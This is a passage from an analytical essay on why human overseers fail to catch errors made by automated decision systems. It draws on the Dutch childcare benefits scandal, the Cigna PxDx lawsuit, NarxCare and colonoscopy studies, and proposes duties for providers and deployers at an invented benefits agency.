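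The researchers then gave participants feedback, paid them for being right and added strong graphical warnings. Participants followed the advice less often, but they departed from it more when it was closer to the truth. The warnings led people to override more correct outputs without a matching increase in the errors they corrected.

The participants were lay people deciding on bail, while *Loomis* concerned professional judges passing sentence. A judge who has seen thousands of defendants might make better use of a warning. Warnings do sometimes work. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute ran three experiments in a medical setting and found that warnings about the risk of error made participants less likely to adopt an AI's bias. These warnings may have worked because a biased AI repeats the same kind of mistake, which someone on their guard has a chance of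 noticing, whereas a risk score's mistakes may have nothing visible in common.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authorities used a "risk classification model" to score how likely applications for childcare benefits were to be inaccurate. When the model selected parents, the authorities suspended their benefits and investigated them. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the civil servants who used the model could not see details of the information behind a score. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and non-citizens received higher risk scores. The model also changed as it learned, without a programmer making each change.

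Amnesty International based this account on government documents, parliamentary debates and a 2020 investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority, *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen: De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, which covers the use of nationality as an indicator in the model. Amnesty's statement about what officials could see is therefore second-hand, but it is consistent with the rest of the account. An official who saw "not a Dutch citizen" among the reasons for a score might have objected, or asked how many other files had the same reason. Without the reasons, officials would not have been able to detect the discrimination from any single file.

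Withholding the reason for a flag can also distort the review. A reviewer who knows that a file was flagged for a possible second job can check for that and stop, but one who knows only that the file is suspicious has to look for anything wrong. If a reviewer makes ten separate checks and an honest applicant has a 5% chance of an innocent slip on each, about 40% of honest files will contain at least one slip. The reviewer may then take the slip as confirmation of the score, even if it has nothing to do with why the model flagged the file. Dutch authorities did treat parents as fraudsters over a missing signature or a late payment, though Amnesty International does not claim that officials reasoned this way.

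The parents also lacked information. The authorities asked them for more evidence but consistently refused to explain what was missing or incorrect when the parents asked, so the people best able to correct a mistake had to guess what it was.

Better information alone would not have prevented the Dutch scandal, in which tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud. The government fell over it in 2021. Amnesty International lists many other causes, including harsh rules and rigid readings of the law, and treats the model as only a small part of the problem. The tax authorities also had a financial reason to recover money whether or not an accusation was correct, so a well-informed official might still have stopped a parent's payments.

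### What explanations do for error detection

The obvious response to an unexplained score is to require an explanation. Selbst describes the best-known success, a 2015 study by Rich Caruana and colleagues of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. Because the researchers had built the model with rules people could read, they discovered that it rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. The pattern in the data was real, probably because asthma patients notice breathing trouble early and hospitals treat them urgently. But a doctor who gave them less care because of the prediction would have endangered them.

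The explanation worked because it conflicted with something doctors already knew. Selbst adds that if the model had instead linked pneumonia to skin cancer, the doctors could have understood the rule without knowing whether to believe it. An explanation also covers only what the program took into account. The explanation "two jobs" would let a caseworker clear a hotel cleaner in a minute, but no explanation of the score will mention a landlord's letter that the program never received.

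Results from experiments are mixed. Of Vaccaro and colleagues' two reviews, only the more recent, from 2026, found a benefit from explanations. But it compares different experiments, which may have varied in other ways. The benefit is also an improvement over people working alone, which does not show whether people given explanations caught more of the AI's errors. The 2025 study of fact-checkers points against a benefit, since the most helpful assistance also did the most damage.

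These findings can all be true together. The program that gets 500 of 10,000 claims wrong leaves a total of 585 errors when caseworkers catch 40% of its errors and overrule 3% of its right outputs. Suppose that explanations only make the caseworkers more inclined to accept its outputs, so that they now catch 30% of the errors and overrule 2% of the right outputs. They correct 50 fewer of the program's mistakes, yet the total falls to 540. If an experiment measured only accuracy, the explanations would appear to be a success, even though they made the caseworkers worse at catching failures, which is what the regulator wanted overseers to do. Researchers therefore need to report separately what happens when the AI is wrong.

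### Getting knowledge to the people who can use it

A provider can disclose the conditions under which its program is known to fail, but to be useful, the disclosure has to be much more specific than the *Loomis* cautions. A caseworker cannot act on a warning that "the program may be inaccurate for some workers". A warning that "flags for a second job are usually wrong if both payslips name the same employer" takes a minute to apply, even at Hilltop, although the supervisor there would still refuse half the requests. Providers can disclose only the failures they have found, and their tests may not include any hotels that pay fortnightly.

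The program can also indicate how uncertain it is about each case. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that showing confidence scores does not consistently help, but they describe a promising variant called conformal prediction. The program offers a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. On some tasks, restricting people's choices this way has made people and program more accurate together.

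However, the guarantee is an average, and it holds only while new cases resemble those the designers used to set it. A program can meet a 95% guarantee and still be confidently wrong about every member of a group that makes up 3% of cases. Hotel workers could be such a group, and no caseworker would see their files under this arrangement.

Reports on patterns can show what individual caseworkers cannot see. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone watches results across many cases and can have the program retrained or the work reorganised. At Riverside, a monthly report would probably expose the payslip problem. Caseworkers there clear 52% of all flags, so they would be expected to clear about 16 of the 30 hotel flags, but they will clear 24 if they treat these like other honest claims. At Hilltop,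 the usual rate would predict two cleared flags among the 30, and the actual number would be about three, a difference nobody would notice. A report compiled from overrides therefore works best where caseworkers already correct the program's mistakes. Hilltop would have to investigate a random sample of its flags thoroughly before it had any pattern to report.

Only the provider can change how the program counts payslips, so what caseworkers learn has to reach it. Riverside's staff could clear 24 hotel workers a month for years without the provider hearing of it. The AI Act requires deployers to tell providers about risks, but one wrong flag on one cleaner does not look like a risk. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a compliance officer could monitor communication between frontline staff and developers. It would help if caseworkers recorded a reason for each override in a form that somebody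 could count. It would also help if the provider told caseworkers when it had fixed a fault, so that they stopped correcting for it.

Only the claimant already knows how many jobs they have. Amnesty International wants governments to give people meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions, however much a human was involved. An agency might object that this would teach fraudsters how to avoid detection, and that is a reasonable concern about thresholds and weights. But a letter stating that the claimant appears to have two jobs would reveal very little about how the program works, and an honest cleaner could answer it with a note from the hotel.

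## How do workload and incentives stop people from catching errors?

A process inefficiency is a feature of the work, such as caseload, sequence or incentives, that stops people from using knowledge they have, or could easily get, to catch errors. For example, a note from the hotel helps the cleaner only if a caseworker has time to read it and nothing to lose by believing it. Disclosing more about the program would do little about Hilltop's caseload or its supervisor.

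### Counting the hours

Suppose the agency extends its program to every benefit it pays, and the program now flags 10,000 files a month. Managers time a careful reading of the papers, without phone calls, at 12 minutes. The work would then take

10,000 × 12 minutes = 120,000 minutes = 2,000 hours

The agency's four reviewers have 150 working hours each, or 600 in total, which leaves 3.6 minutes a file. Training and a clearer screen might save some time, but probably not the 1,400 hours the agency is short. The agency has four honest options.

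| Choice | What the agency does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| More staff | Employs 14 reviewers instead of four | The cost of ten more salaries |
| Fewer flags | Raises the threshold until the program flags 3,000 files | Any fraud in the other 7,000 |
| Tiered review | Spends 12 minutes on each of 2,000 files and 90 seconds on each of 8,000 | Any real review of the 8,000 |
| No claim of individual review | Tells claimants that the program decides most cases | The right to call these human decisions, and any exemption that comes with it |

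If an agency chooses none of them, its reviewers get 3.6 minutes per file by default. Twelve minutes is also a modest standard. Riverside allows 90 minutes per file, which includes time to phone an employer, and at that rate the same files would need 100 reviewers.

Tiered review is the obvious compromise, but if the agency sorts files by the program's confidence, the program's most confident mistakes go into the pile that gets 90 seconds per file. The agency could take 200 files at random from that pile and give them 12 minutes each. This would take 40 hours and cut the time for each remaining file from 90 seconds to about 74. That is a small loss because nobody can investigate a claim in 90 seconds anyway.

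*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews in the US food benefits program, suggests that reviewers' time can matter as much as the quality of the software. When reviewers looked only at cases the AI had flagged, 17 jurisdictions met a target for payment errors if the AI detected 60% of detectable errors and reviewers corrected 80% of the real errors it flagged. The number was also 17 if the AI detected 80% and reviewers corrected 60%. Adding ordinary reviews raised the number to 25 in the first scenario and 24 in the second, partly because those reviews can find errors in cases the AI did not flag.

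People seem to know that they check less when they are short of time. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI tools said they adjusted their checks to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One described being "more mindless" when rushing. This is sometimes sensible, since trivial tasks need little checking. But Hilltop's caseworkers do not choose which files to skim, and the outcome of a file that is routine for them may determine whether someone can pay the rent.

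### The Cigna lawsuit

The central issue in a lawsuit against Cigna, an American health insurer, is whether anyone reviews each claim. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the suit, filed in July 2023, alleges that Cigna used software called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to reject hundreds of thousands of claims automatically. The plaintiffs say that California law required Cigna to examine each claim individually.

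Cigna denies wrongdoing. It called the suit baseless in a statement quoted in Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* and said only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. It also argued that the plaintiffs had pleaded no facts showing an illegal scheme.

In March 2025, a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that the judge found none of the plaintiffs had alleged enough to support a claim for denied benefits, but allowed them to amend. The judge also accepted that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment.

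One named plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two. That month, both sides asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had by then produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses were due to keep giving evidence into October. Under the proposed timetable, the two sides would argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. These rulings and filings do not settle whether Cigna reviewed claims as the law requires. A similar suit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

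The capacity calculation would help resolve the factual dispute. If the evidence shows how many claims Cigna denied through PxDx, how many people approved the denials and how many hours they spent on them, a court can calculate the most time anyone could have spent on each claim.

### When the program answers first

A caseworker who opens a file already marked as likely fraud starts from the program's answer, and may look for reasons to confirm it. Psychologists call this pull towards an initial figure or answer "anchoring". It makes automation bias more likely, even in people who have the time and skill to reach their own view.

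Experiments may exaggerate how common automation bias is at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had no stake in questions such as whether a defendant would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias gave experts tasks that suited their work. When studies of experts doing realistic tasks did find bias, it was much weaker.

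Wrong advice from an AI can sway experts too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked medical experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In 560 assessments with the AI, they switched to its side of an important 25% threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The rate of automation bias, meaning switches from right to wrong, was about 7% with or without time pressure. Time pressure seemed to make the resulting errors larger, but there were too few cases for a formal test.

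### Rare errors and frequent alerts

A Hilltop caseworker handles 25 files a day. If the program is wrong in 5% of them, the caseworker encounters roughly one error a day. At 1%, it is one every four working days, and at 0.1%, one every two months. The checks in between find nothing wrong, which can make checking seem unnecessary. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, and concludes that more accurate output can become harder to verify. Noticing errors also keeps people alert. A person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* started checking more carefully after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

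Too many alerts cause the opposite problem. A caseworker who sees a warning on every other file will learn to close warnings without reading them, including the few that matter. In a Norwegian study of software that marks possible growths during colonoscopies, some doctors found the software's sound signal disturbing, and false markings could be exhausting.

Designers can measure the burden an alert will place on doctors before turning it on. Seymour, Leas and colleagues (2016), in *Prescription reporting with immediate medication utilization mapping (PRIMUM)*, recorded when an alert about risky opioid and sedative prescriptions would have fired, without showing it to doctors. They then changed its thresholds. The alert would have fired in 1.3% of all patient encounters, but in about 22% of those in which someone prescribed the drugs. A doctor who often prescribes them would judge the burden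 by the second figure.

### Why better AI makes checking costlier to reward

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that employers must pay more to keep people vigilant as AI improves. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, an organisation may therefore delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps its staff engaged.

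Yin, Su and Li derive this result as a special case of a more general one in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). In their model, the employer can see whether the final decision is right, but not how much effort the worker put in. Effort catches some of the AI's errors and never makes a correct output wrong, so f is zero in the override formula. Checking therefore raises accuracy by e × c, the AI's error rate times the share of its errors that the worker catches. This gain shrinks as the AI improves.

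Suppose that a careful check costs a caseworker effort worth €1 and catches 80% of errors, and that the agency pays a bonus for every correct final decision. Checking is worthwhile for the caseworker only if

bonus × e × 0.8 is at least €1

The bonus must be at least €25 if the program's error rate is 5%, and at least €125 if it is 1%. The agency pays it on nearly every file, because the program gets most of them right without help. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on whether final decisions are correct, even if the rule is more elaborate, the cost of sustaining any given level of effort grows without limit as errors become rarer, although it may grow more slowly than in this example.

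The proof does not cover a bonus paid only when a caseworker overrules the program and turns out to be right. In the example, this bonus would cost the agency about €1 a file at either error rate. But it would encourage guessing, since a caseworker who overrules a doubtful output might win €125 and would lose nothing if the program was right. The agency would need to penalize wrong overrides, which would make caseworkers fear blame again. Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors and rewarding people who catch them, so that the reward no longer depends on how often the AI fails.

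The theory assumes that workers know the AI's error rate and respond rationally to money, but real people may do neither. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found that performance bonuses had no consistent effect in an experiment with 2,784 people. Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more, and sceptics caught errors more reliably than enthusiasts. The bonuses may have been too small, so this result does not refute the paradox, but it should discourage an agency from relying on pay alone.

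*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide limited effort between doing each project well and completing more projects. If they judge the AI's ability accurately, a better AI always improves the joint result. If they overrate it, they can withdraw so much effort that a better AI lowers the joint result over some range. If they underrate it, a better AI still improves the result, but more slowly. The model suggests that an agency upgrading its program should worry more about staff who trust it too much than about staff who trust it too little.

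### The price of disagreeing

At Hilltop, a caseworker can accept a flag with one click, but must write to the supervisor to release a payment. If the request takes nine minutes, it uses up half the time available for the next file. Beck and colleagues tested a milder version of this imbalance. Participants checked an AI's readings of carbon emissions from tables in company reports. Some only had to mark an error, while others also had to supply the correction. Those with the extra work corrected less and accepted more wrong suggestions. The participants were online workers with little at stake, but the extra work was also much lighter than writing a request that a supervisor rejects half the time.

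Blame has a similar effect. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, it makes a caseworker demand more certainty before releasing a payment. American doctors face a harder version of this problem with NarxCare, a commercial system that scores patients' risk of harm from opioids. It shows doctors and pharmacists the score along with the patient's prescription history. NarxCare draws on state prescription databases, which law enforcement can also access, according to *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*.

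A doctor who prescribes opioids to a patient with a high risk score may later have to explain an overdose that the score seemed to predict. A doctor who refuses may leave a patient in severe pain, but that error is less likely to appear in any record. The risk of blame therefore pushes doctors towards refusal. Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, write that reports of patients being denied pain treatment because of these scores are increasing, particularly in marginalised communities.

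The doctor's decision would be easier if the score were clearly reliable. NarxCare's published documentation reports a precision of 0.75, meaning that three out of four people it flags go on to have the predicted outcome. When Wang, Stofer and colleagues rebuilt the model from that documentation and tested it on two large sets of patient records, precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.32. A doctor who refused everyone flagged would wrongly suspect one patient in four if the company's figure is right, but about two in three even at the highest precision the rebuilt model reached.

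The researchers do not say that NarxCare's scores are wrong. Their records covered addiction treatment and diagnosed harms, while the company trained its model on overdose deaths, and the product may use steps the documentation leaves out. But a doctor cannot tell which figure applies to a particular patient. Sources also disagree about how many doctors face this problem. Wang, Stofer and colleagues say that over 20 states have built NarxCare into their monitoring programs, while *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* reports that it is in 52 of 54 such programs in the United States.

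Appeals could in principle correct what overseers miss, but they come after the harm and too late for caseworkers to learn much from them. If an appeal takes two months, a Hilltop caseworker handles about 1,000 more flags before hearing that the first decision was wrong. The agency could instead let claimants reply before it stops their payments. A two-week delay would mean paying up to half a month's support on each of Hilltop's 400 fraudulent claims, but it would give the 540 honest claimants whose payments now stop each month a chance to keep them.

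### Do people lose the skill to check?

Colonoscopy offers a way to test Bainbridge's warning that skills fade without use, because doctors sometimes work with detection software and sometimes without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. The study compared the three months before four Polish centres introduced the software with the three months after. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The comparison was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some or all of the fall.

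A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. The trial counted the examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
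|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from those before they had it. The data for experienced doctors are hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the Polish study's main estimate, but they don't rule out a smaller one. Some inexperienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase.

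The trial does not straightforwardly contradict the Polish result, because Pedersen and colleagues measured skill after the software was removed, and Budzyń and colleagues measured it while doctors were still using the software on other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, which would reassure a hospital that plans to switch the tool off. But an overseer needs independent skill while the tool is in use, and the Polish study is closer to that situation.

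Other studies suggest that the loss is not general. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after the software was introduced, though doctors may have improved with experience over that time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with the software later performed better on their own than those who had trained conventionally, but it compared only six doctors.

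### Changing the work

Asking caseworkers to form a view before they see the program's answer should weaken anchoring. It also makes agreement more informative, because a second opinion adds little if it copies the first. But the medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave their own estimates first and still abandoned some correct ones after seeing the AI's advice. In a benefits office, caseworkers who receive only flagged files know the program's answer before they open one, so the agency would have to mix in unflagged files to hide it. Adding one unflagged file for each of the 10,000 flagged ones would double the work to 4,000 hours, but using 500 of each would take only 200.

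A cheaper approach is to direct attention to the cases most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors worked through six fictional cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating averaged from three other AI models. This group's reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Unlike the general warnings in *Loomis*, the rating was specific to each case. But the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six cases, far more than most offices would see, and if all the models make the same error, a green light could make it harder to catch.

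If reviewers had to give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, an override would no longer take extra work. Beck and colleagues' experiment shows that unequal work discourages corrections, though it did not test whether equalising the work restores them. Staff might paste in a standard sentence. Writing for one minute on each of 10,000 files would also take 167 hours, more than a quarter of the four reviewers' available time. Choosing a reason from a short list in ten seconds would take 28 hours and still let managers count the reasons given.

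The main argument for rotation is that people can watch a quiet display well for only half an hour. A caseworker with a queue of files is doing a different task, so frequent breaks from the screen may not help much. Moving caseworkers between flagged files and ordinary investigations seems more promising, since they would practise telling fraud from honesty for themselves. The agency would lose some efficiency at each handover, and caseworkers who move too often may not notice patterns such as the hotels' fortnightly payslips.

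Practicing without the tool could help people keep their skills, but the benefit is uncertain. The Polish doctors each still did about 34 unaided examinations in the three months after the software arrived, and their results got worse anyway. If the software caused the decline, that much practice was not enough to prevent it. Unaided practice can also leave the affected person worse off. Inexperienced Norwegian doctors found growths in about eight more of every 100 examinations with the software than before they had it, so a hospital that made them work without it might miss some growths. Practicing on simulated cases or old files avoids this risk, but it takes staff time.

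The agency could address blame directly by promising not to discipline a caseworker who releases a payment for a recorded reason that the file supports, even if the claim proves fraudulent. This protection should not cover patterns of bad overrides, since most of the judges whom Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. An employer also controls only part of the risk. A hospital can promise not to punish a doctor for a well-reasoned prescription to a patient with a high NarxCare score, but it cannot make that promise for a licensing board or a prosecutor.

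## How can a rule cover the whole system, and who should hold the duties?

An agency can lighten caseloads, make overrides easier and protect caseworkers from blame, but its next reorganisation may undo these changes. To make them last, a regulator needs a rule for the whole joint system, and what that rule should require depends on what the person is there to do. Policymakers who require a human in the loop rarely specify this, according to Crootof and colleagues. Without a stated purpose, designers cannot tell which powers and information the person needs, and nobody can judge whether adding the person worked.

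### Nine jobs for a person

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person may play. The table applies them to a caseworker in the invented benefits agency.

| Role | What the caseworker would do | What the caseworker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch wrong flags, allow for unusual circumstances, counter bias | Power to change the outcome, and facts the program lacks |
| Resilience | Keep rent payments going when the program fails | An alarm, power to stop the program, and a way to pay by hand |
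| Justificatory | Give the claimant reasons for the decision | The program's actual reasons, but no power to change the decision |
| Dignitary | Treat the claimant as a person and hear their account | Time with the claimant |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision | Power, information, judgment and time to make it |
| Stand-in | Show the public that the agency has done something | Nothing beyond being there |
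| Friction | Slow the program down | A step the program cannot skip |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job | A post |
| Interface | Enter claimants' details and explain the results | Knowledge of the program's terms and screens |

Correction covers several tasks. One is fixing plain errors, as when a caseworker clears the hotel cleaners. Another is catching output that is sound in general but does not fit the person. For example, a program may estimate a treatment's risk by assuming that blood transfusions are available, and so mislead a doctor whose patient refuses them on religious grounds. A third is countering bias, which requires looking at results for many claimants, so an agency may do better to give that task to an analyst.

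People also disagree about what dignity requires. On the strong view, a human's presence is itself a form of respect, so a caseworker who phones every claimant but cannot release a payment would be enough. On the weaker view, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, the person has to do something useful, such as considering the claimant's circumstances or giving them a way to contest the decision.

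Organisations admit to some of these roles more readily than others. Professionals who want to keep their jobs often argue that they are needed to catch errors. This may be true, but if errors are the real concern, a better algorithm might deal with them more cheaply. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) uses its title term, modelled on "greenwashing", for language about humans in the loop that makes a system look good without disclosing its weaknesses. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could scrutinise organisations less if they state and defend a role for the human, and that those that refuse could face fines or a presumption of bad faith in court.

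The benefits agency mainly needs people to correct its program's errors, the worst of which is stopping honest people's rent money. Hilltop's caseworkers have neither the time nor the authority to do this. They also cannot justify decisions, because they don't know why the program flagged a claim. In practice they are stand-ins who add a little friction.

### Trains, reactors and medical devices

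American regulators have long written rules that cover machines and their operators together in fields where a mismatch between the two can cause deaths. Crootof and colleagues compare three of these fields.

The Federal Railroad Administration writes the most detailed rules. Some cover positive train control, which automatically stops a train to prevent an accident. Designers must keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, give adequate warning before the operator has to act, and explain what the automation is doing and why. Displays may use no more than seven colours, and urgent information should appear in the centre of the operator's view. The agency also addresses training and fatigue.

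One of its less conspicuous requirements would work well in other fields. Companies must write down their assumptions about human performance in a form that people can later compare with what happens in service. Boeing, for example, assumed that pilots would promptly recognise an MCAS fault. A benefits agency could similarly be required to record its belief that a caseworker with 18 minutes will clear most honest claims, and a thorough investigation of a few dozen files would soon show that the belief is false.

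Nuclear regulation leaves most of the detail to guidance. Since Three Mile Island, certain applicants for reactor construction permits have had to give the NRC a control room design that reflects "state-of-the-art human factor principles", along with a programme for improving procedures and operator training. A separate 563-page guidance document covers displays, alarms, workstations and automation. Applicants have reason to follow the guidance because the NRC can refuse a permit.

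The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, gives the most general instructions. Makers of certain devices, such as machines that perform chest compressions, must test whether the intended users can operate the device effectively with the design and labelling provided. In its guidance, the agency also tells makers to consider where people will use the device, including places with dim light, noise or vibration, and rooms with several models of the same device. It recommends an interface that is "logical and intuitive to use" but does not prescribe a layout, presumably because users and settings vary more than they do in a reactor control room.

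Regulators have begun to apply the same thinking to AI. In 2021, the American, Canadian and British device regulators published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that developers should focus on the performance of the human-AI team rather than the model alone. The principles are not binding, but this one supports regulating joint systems.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency classifies AI by how it shares work with people. At the first level the AI assists a person, at the second it works with them as a team, and at the third it acts largely by itself. Such a classification lets a regulator ask for more evidence as the person does less. The agency's 2024 concept paper set objectives for human factors at the first two levels, and in November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first formal proposal for trustworthy AI.

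Benefits offices vary as much as hospitals do, so rules about colours and screen positions would suit them badly and soon go out of date. General design duties like the FDA's suit them better, provided somebody can refuse approval, as the NRC can, and the benefits agency must record its assumptions, as railway companies do.

The obvious objection is cost. Crootof and colleagues accept that heavy regulation may be harder to justify where failures don't threaten life, but how much harder depends on the costs and benefits in each case. Suppose a caseworker costs the agency €5,000 a month. Giving Hilltop eight more caseworkers and letting them release payments would cost €40,000 a month and prevent 420 wrongful stops, but it would also let through 35 more fraudulent claims. If each of those claims costs €600, the total comes to about €145 for each wrongful stop prevented, much less than most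 people's monthly rent. The same spending would be unreasonable for a program that sorts library reservations.

Cheaper measures can sometimes replace a human overseer. An agency can correct many errors by auditing its program before use, explain its decision in a well-written letter, and partly protect people's dignity by giving them a right to contest the decision. Regulators should consider these measures before they pay for an overseer.

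### What the European supervisor asks of organisations

The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of overseers, such as the belief that these overseers have real authority or know when to step in.

Some of its examples come from offices much like the invented agency. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used a program that sorted jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally override the program, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019), staff were supposed to review debt notices that a computer had produced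 by comparing tax records with the incomes people had reported. Many sent the notices out without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

The EDPS therefore asks for changes to the organisation as well as the software. It wants overseers to have stable working conditions, enough time, relevant expertise, and training that includes examples of the system failing. It wants systems to explain their outputs and interfaces to encourage critical thought. It also recommends outside audits that examine the people as well as the program, and ways for affected people to report mistakes.

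In May 2026, the supervisor turned this advice into about 40 controls, published as the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. Several cover matters that the AI Act's oversight duties leave vague. Operators should have a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks while they are overseeing. They should be able to pause the whole system ("stop the line") without fear of reprisal if they suspect a general fault. At Riverside, a caseworker who noticed what was happening to the hotel workers could use this power to halt flags for second jobs. When the software changes, the organisation should reconsider the oversight too, because earlier training may no longer apply.

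The checklist also calls for more than one person to oversee high-stakes decisions independently. Hilltop already has a second reviewer, but for the wrong decisions, since its supervisor checks releases and nobody checks stops. Suppose Riverside required two caseworkers to reach the same conclusion before stopping a payment. If their mistakes were unrelated, wrongful stops would fall from 120 to 24 a month, and stopped fraudulent claims would fall from 360 to 324. The actual drop in wrongful stops would be smaller, since two people with the same file often make the same mistake. A second 90-minute review of the 480 stopped claims would take 720 hours a month, or about five more caseworkers. The agency would also have to mix in some released files to hide the first decision from the second caseworker.

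One of the EDPS's principles is that an organisation should not use a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly until the organisation has dealt with the risks. Since three out of five of the invented program's flags are wrong, it would fail this requirement even at Riverside. That result is right if a flag stops a payment unless someone intervenes, but it seems too strict if a flag only opens an inquiry. A screening test with many false alarms can still be useful when somebody checks each alarm before anything happens to the claimant.

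Checklists can also become formalities. Hilltop could meet the workload requirement by setting a maximum of 25 files a day, which its caseworkers already handle. It could state in the job description that caseworkers may override the program, while leaving the supervisor in place. The EDPS presents the checklist as a tool for self-assessment, not a formal test of compliance. A regulator who made it a compliance test without adding any numbers would mostly get more paperwork.

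### A rule for the benefits office

A binding rule has to specify who must do what. The draft below assigns each duty to the party that controls what the duty covers. The provider knows how the program works and can change it, while the deployer controls staff, caseloads and powers.

| Subject | The provider must | The deployer must |
|---|---|---|
| Role | State which human roles it has tested the program with | State that the caseworker's main job is to prevent wrongful stops |
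| Information | Show the reason for each flag, and describe known failures in terms a caseworker can apply | Give caseworkers the whole file and the means to contact claimants and employers; report patterns of error to the provider |
| Authority | Build in controls for releasing a payment and pausing the program | Let caseworkers use both without permission, and put any second check on stops |
| Time | Publish the time per flag in its tests, and how well people and program together decided in that time | Allow at least that much time, or show that its own staff do as well with less |
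| Training | Supply examples of right and wrong flags | Train caseworkers on them before they start and after each major update |
| Interface | Make releasing a payment as easy as stopping it | Test the screens with its own caseworkers, and add no extra steps for releases |
| Fallback | Ensure that a breakdown leaves payments running | Keep paying anyone whose flag nobody has had time to review |
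| Records | Log the program's version, the data it used and its reason for each flag | Record each decision, the reason and the time spent; write down its assumptions about caseworkers and compare them with results |

The duty on time is meant to fill a gap in the AI Act. If every provider had to publish its joint results and the time per flag that produced them, an agency could compare products on both. A provider that tested its program with only five minutes per flag would have to publish poor results. One that exaggerated its results would risk being caught when deployers compared them with their own records.

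The fallback duty determines who is harmed by a staff shortage. Hilltop's two caseworkers have 300 working hours a month, enough to review 200 flags for 90 minutes each. If they work as well as Riverside's and handle a typical mix of claims, they will stop 72 fraudulent claims and 24 honest ones. The other 800 claimants will continue to receive their money.

| Hilltop, per month | Now | With the rule and no new staff |
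|---|---|---|
| Honest claims stopped | 540 | 24 |
| Fraudulent claims stopped | 395 | 72 |

The agency would pay 323 more fraudulent claims and stop 516 fewer honest ones. This is an improvement if a wrongful stop does at least about 63% as much harm as a wrongful payment. If the agency dislikes the result, it can hire caseworkers or raise the threshold for a flag. At present, it can save on salaries while honest claimants bear the consequences. But fraudsters might learn that the office is overloaded, so the agency would have to make it hard to predict which flags it will review.

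The rule should also treat a large change in staffing like a large change in software, so an agency that cut many of its caseworkers would have to show again that the joint system works.

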